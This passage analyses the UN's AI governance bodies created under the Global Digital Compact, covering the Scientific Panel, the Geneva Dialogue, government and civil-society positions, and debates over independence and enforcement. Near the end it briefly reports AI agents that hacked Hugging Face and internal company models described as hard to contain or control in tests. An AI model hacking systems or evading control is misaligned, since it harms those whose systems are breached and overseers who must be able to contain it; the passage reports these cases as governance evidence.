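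A later brief deals with countries' capacity to use and govern AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, listed on 20 November, argues that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and that they can use tests written by native speakers to check how well a system works in their own languages. Neither subject was among the examples of future briefs that members gave in July, which included the environment and child safety.

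Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, said in a UN press release that the report had put the unequal spread of AI's benefits on the record in a form "impossible to set aside". Resolution 79/325 encourages UN agencies to take the Panel's work into account when they help countries build AI capacity. But governments set aside advisory reports fairly often, and the resolution doesn't ask them to respond to a finding or explain why they ignored it.

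### The first Dialogue

The Assembly's president opened the process at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first full Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

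More than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 other organisations. These figures come from *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. If the delegations all came from UN member states, at most 30 members were missing, so at least 88 of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count took part. The Dialogue therefore kept the compact's promise on inclusion.

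CADE's totals aren't broken down by country, so they don't show whether, or at what level, the United States and China took part. This matters because companies from those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

The Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report. Government and stakeholder sessions followed, then discussions on subjects such as AI's social and economic effects and the gap between countries with AI capacity and those without it. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that he also called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust".

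The co-chairs published their summary in September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide who benefits, so closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
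- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to any of this. The four areas do not include red lines or control over advanced systems, although Guterres had made red lines a priority and the Panel had warned about control only days before. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These differences cover most of what governments would have to settle before agreeing on anything more specific.

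### The timetable to the high-level review

The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea to co-chair the second Dialogue. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold the consultations on "common understandings". The results are due as an input to the high-level review of the compact in September 2027. Governments have not yet had to agree on anything of substance through the Dialogue.

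The Assembly may also decide at the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The resolution has no expiry date, so both bodies would probably continue if the Assembly decides nothing. The February vote suggests that a comfortable majority would support them if the Assembly voted again. Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so a decision during the 2027–28 session to close the Panel could cut them short.

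Delegations at the review will be able to check dates and documents easily. The Dialogue was launched and first met on the schedule set by the resolution, and the Panel had a report ready for Geneva. Appointing the Panel's members was the slow step. It took nearly six months from the resolution, which helps explain why they had to write their first report so quickly. Effects on national law or on the conduct of AI developers will be much harder to judge, because governments never asked anyone to track them, and a minister who rewrote a bill after reading the July report would have no duty to tell the UN.

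## How governments, civil society and analysts judge the result

Governments asked nobody to measure the compact's effects, so the verdicts on it are mostly opinions, many of them from people who were involved. Diplomats negotiated the texts, campaigners lobbied over them, and several of the analysts spoke in Geneva or took part in the talks. They are well placed to describe how governments bargained and what they left out, but their involvement gives them little insight into whether AI has become safer or more widely shared.

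### The American objection

The United States has been the harshest critic. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, the American representative called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. She wanted the organisation to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press article *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

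The charge of overreach is weak against the Panel. Article 13 of the UN Charter tells the Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation, including in economic and social fields, and a panel that summarises research without recommending policy is very close to a study. The charge makes more sense as a worry about what might come next. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that governments could use the high-level review to add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or to start work on a legal instrument.

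Guterres answered complaints about the selection by saying that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed the candidates. His answer doesn't explain why these 40 were chosen over more than 2,500 others, so the complaint has some merit, but it is a better reason to publish the criteria than to oppose both bodies. The United Kingdom voted for the list and asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

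American conduct before February is hard to reconcile with the objection. The Biden administration joined the consensus on the compact in 2024, and the Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, though it could easily have objected. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (United Nations). On the AI resolution, the American delegation stressed the participation of women and girls, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

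Four weeks later, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the administration hopes to set standards in practice by exporting American technology, and regards international rules as an obstacle. The administration's AI Action Plan had already made that case in July, a month before the resolution passed, so American silence in August was poor evidence of support. The same may be true of the silence of other states that let the text pass.

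### What other governments wanted

The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, has argued throughout for a full part in shaping AI governance and for help in building its members' own capacity. Iraq, speaking for the bloc in August 2025, said that its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had compromised on these priorities. Uruguay, speaking for it in February, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Even the compact's largest group of supporters seems to regard the two bodies as only part of what it wanted.

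China has asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and at the UN in September 2025 it argued that AI governance must not become a game for wealthy nations. CSIS sees this as a strategy by the Chinese Communist Party to blunt American leadership and win influence while Washington withdraws. China is also promoting its own AI cooperation organisation, which may compete with the UN. The motives CSIS describes are plausible, but they don't invalidate the complaint about exclusion, since more than a hundred governments had joined none of the main initiatives outside the UN.

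The European Union cares most about the Panel's scientific independence and the place of companies and civil society in the Dialogue. Denmark, speaking for the EU in August 2025, was pleased with the outcome on both. In February, Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other states, called the Panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy".

Ukraine was one of those 15, but it abstained because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's representative said he was closely linked to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

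Governments and other groups also want different things from the Dialogue. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*. The process so far may reasonably look like a success to a government that wanted training and computing power and a disappointment to a safety researcher.

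Within months of adopting the compact, member states were uncomfortable repeating its language in other UN resolutions, according to an April 2025 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. This was most visible in a resolution on information technology and development. The brief does not link the reluctance to the AI paragraphs in particular, but it suggests that the consensus of September 2024 was fairly weak.

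### Human rights and a say in the talks

Soon after the Compact's adoption, 22 organisations and two individual experts signed ARTICLE 19's joint statement, *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. The signatories included the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the digital-rights groups Access Now, the Association for Progressive Communications and Global Partners Digital. They welcomed the explicit application of human rights law to digital technology. Their main complaint was that governments had left out an earlier Assembly resolution's promise to stop using technologies incompatible with human rights. They feared that readers would take the weaker text as the new standard.

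That risk is probably small. A later resolution does not cancel an earlier one by leaving something out, and the reluctance the South Centre describes makes the compact's wording less likely to displace stronger wording elsewhere.

The signatories also complained that the negotiation lacked transparency and made little use of their submissions. Peter Micek of Access Now, interviewed in CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, said there had been a genuine effort to include diverse voices, but groups were left wondering whether anyone had considered their input. Rahimi-Midani writes that in the second round of talks, negotiators invited civil society, academics and companies only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

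The Dialogue has been more open. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. They are mostly critical of the Dialogue, so their praise here carries some weight. Governments have let outsiders into the meetings much more readily than into the drafting, and Global Partners Digital rates the process "partly open" in *UN AI Governance*.

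In its October 2025 *Global Digital Compact Townhall meeting*, ARTICLE 19 objected that governments had put human rights into the Dialogue's mandate but not the Panel's. The Panel still made human rights, information and democracy one of the seven domains of its first report, so the omission has done little visible harm so far.

The division among governments is harder to overcome. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva, where one of the scholars spoke at a side event. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked for AI governance grounded in human rights law. Short speeches are a rough guide to government policy, and Japan's omission is a reason not to read this as a split between democracies and other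 states. The comparison still suggests that human rights will be a difficult basis for the "common understandings" due in 2027.

The three scholars think universal access to AI is a more promising basis. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, dispute that more access is good in itself. They want governments to ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. The Panel's evidence on chatbots in Turkish schools partly supports their view.

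### The power of companies

*Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) collects seven early assessments. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social performance, counted ten requests to technology companies alongside more than a hundred commitments by states. He thought most of the requests were laudable. But one invites companies to help develop the frameworks that would hold them accountable, which he compared to self-regulation by an industry with a poor record of it. Lauren Compere, an investor, shared this worry but still found the compact useful because it gives shareholders a standard set of demands to put to company boards.

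Critics have since turned to the Panel. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this omission will carry over into policy. He concedes that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The Panel therefore addressed corporate responsibility, including companies' control over safety testing, but Aneja and Gupta are right that it seldom attributed a harm to a particular actor.

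The proposed AI fund has attracted a similar objection. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that if large technology firms contribute money, models or computing power, poorer countries may become more dependent on them. Guterres's plan partly addresses this, because governments and philanthropies would supply most of the capital. The objection would be much stronger if the companies ended up paying instead.

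Campaigners for children's rights are happier. Before the Geneva meeting, 5Rights Foundation complained in *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026) that there was "no shortage of principles" two years after the compact and that the challenge was to act on them. Afterwards, in *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, it welcomed a new coalition of states and UN agencies for children's rights in AI. 5Rights had led the campaign for the coalition, but the coalition is still one of the few tangible results of the meeting besides a summary.

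### Wide membership and weak powers

Most analysts agree that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. They differ over whether this trade-off was worth making. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a September article by Joris de Mooij, contains the clearest statement of it. De Mooij is not a neutral observer, since he co-wrote Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which has a chapter on why the UN must lead. In a second article for the Center in November, he argued that the new co-chairs should use the Panel's findings to guide the next round of consultations. That is sensible, but governments that understand a risk may still disagree about who should bear the burden of reducing it.

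Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the two bodies a "symbolic triumph" that looked mostly powerless, but concluded that imperfect cooperation is better than none. Aneja and Gupta are more critical. They think another conversation adds little unless it leads to disclosure rules and enforceable limits, because researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed in Geneva. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* likewise proposes judging the Dialogue by follow-through rather than attendance, meaning a short list of workstreams, named people in charge of them and a reporting cycle.

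It is fair to judge the Compact by whether it leads to lasting governance, but smaller forums haven't clearly met that standard either. Oweke observes that the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi attracted attention and money but struggled to turn their declarations into lasting governance. Giving up universal membership would therefore not guarantee stronger commitments.

There is also useful work that needs no enforcement. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Companies in small countries could then show that they comply with several countries' rules without paying for separate certification in each. Involving nearly every government is a clear advantage for this kind of work.

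### A panel that states appoint

Governments disagreed about the Panel's independence from the start. In the June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted some government guidance on administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence. Iran said in August 2025 that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

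Appointment by states is less of a threat to the AI Panel's independence than it sounds. Oweke compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Its assessments take six or seven years, and governments still treat them as authoritative. States have much less control over the AI Panel because no government approves its text once the members are appointed.

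Oweke is more worried about the lack of operating rules. Governments could not agree on operating principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency", so the experts have to write their own procedures while producing a report every year. Thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports so that they can come out faster. Oweke took part in the negotiations and is criticising a deal that his own side accepted, so this part of his testimony is fairly reliable.

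Commercial influence looks like the larger risk. Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Chatham House warned in 2025 that the secretariat would apparently rely on voluntary funding, including from such firms. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel's central warning, about inadequate safeguards, reflects poorly on the companies. But members only have to disclose their conflicts of interest, which doesn't remove them.

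### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

According to the South Centre, developed countries resisted new UN bodies during the compact's negotiation, partly because they expected duplication. The most obvious overlap is with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the Panel.

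The two cover much of the same ground on capabilities, misuse and loss of control. The Panel also deals with agriculture, culture, jobs and development, and it must present its findings to a meeting open to every government. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew six ideas from a meeting of experts that July, before the compact was adopted. One was that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because broad participation makes the work slower and its conclusions less clear. On that view, a fast, narrow report and a broader UN one are a reasonable division of labour.

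The head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, co-led the Dialogue's session on safety. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, she hoped the Panel would bring coherence to separate efforts such as the UK-funded safety report. Bengio's role in both should help, but it also means that any agreement between the two reports does not come from fully independent sources.

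### A forum without American support

CSIS concluded in 2025 that Washington's rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance". Aneja and Gupta report that the United States stayed outside the Geneva meeting or on its edges, and that smaller allies often follow its positions. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in the summer's AI summits.

How much this matters depends on what the UN process is meant to do. Chatham House accepts that it cannot constrain either power, and expects it to be most useful for helping other countries make their rules compatible. Those countries buy AI systems, regulate their use and run the schools and hospitals that adopt them, so they can achieve a good deal without American consent. American companies have also taken part, with Microsoft and Meta both speaking at the launch in 2025.

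American companies develop many of the most advanced AI models, and limits on those models would be very hard to apply to the companies if the US government objected. In setting such limits, a forum without the United States can do little more than collect evidence and put pressure on Washington.

### Whether the design is too light

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance was among those who asked for more attention to dangerous AI systems before governments had drafted anything. Its submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, called for a focus on the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because nobody could reliably align them with human values. The submission came too early to judge the result, but it means governments had heard the concern.

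In 2025, Chatham House asked whether the new bodies could warn of a looming AI catastrophe and then broker the cooperation needed to prevent it. The Panel's brief on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face is a partly encouraging sign that they can give warnings, although it came after the hack. Nobody has yet tried to broker that kind of cooperation.

The Advisory Body's thresholds for reconsidering an international agency included the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest of these models. Some insiders thought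 the problem could be fixed, and others said training should stop.

On a plain reading, the world has reached that threshold or come very near it, which makes the criticism that the design is too light much stronger than it was in 2024. The employees' fears are not test results, and "hard to contain" is weaker than "impossible to contain". But the threshold concerned what might happen, and these employees work much more closely with the systems than any diplomat does.

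A stronger body might not have worked. Inspectors would need access to models that companies hold mostly in the United States and China, and the American government objects even to a panel that writes reports. Governments probably couldn't have agreed on anything stronger. Still, one speaker at the Geneva meeting called for a pathway towards an AI governance agency, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*.

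On 23 November, the day before the Axios report, Guterres called for a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That deadline falls about two months after the high-level review is due to begin. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the idea. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but could not abolish it, because the Assembly created it. Dropping the framework would be easier, since Guterres has asked for it but the Assembly has not.
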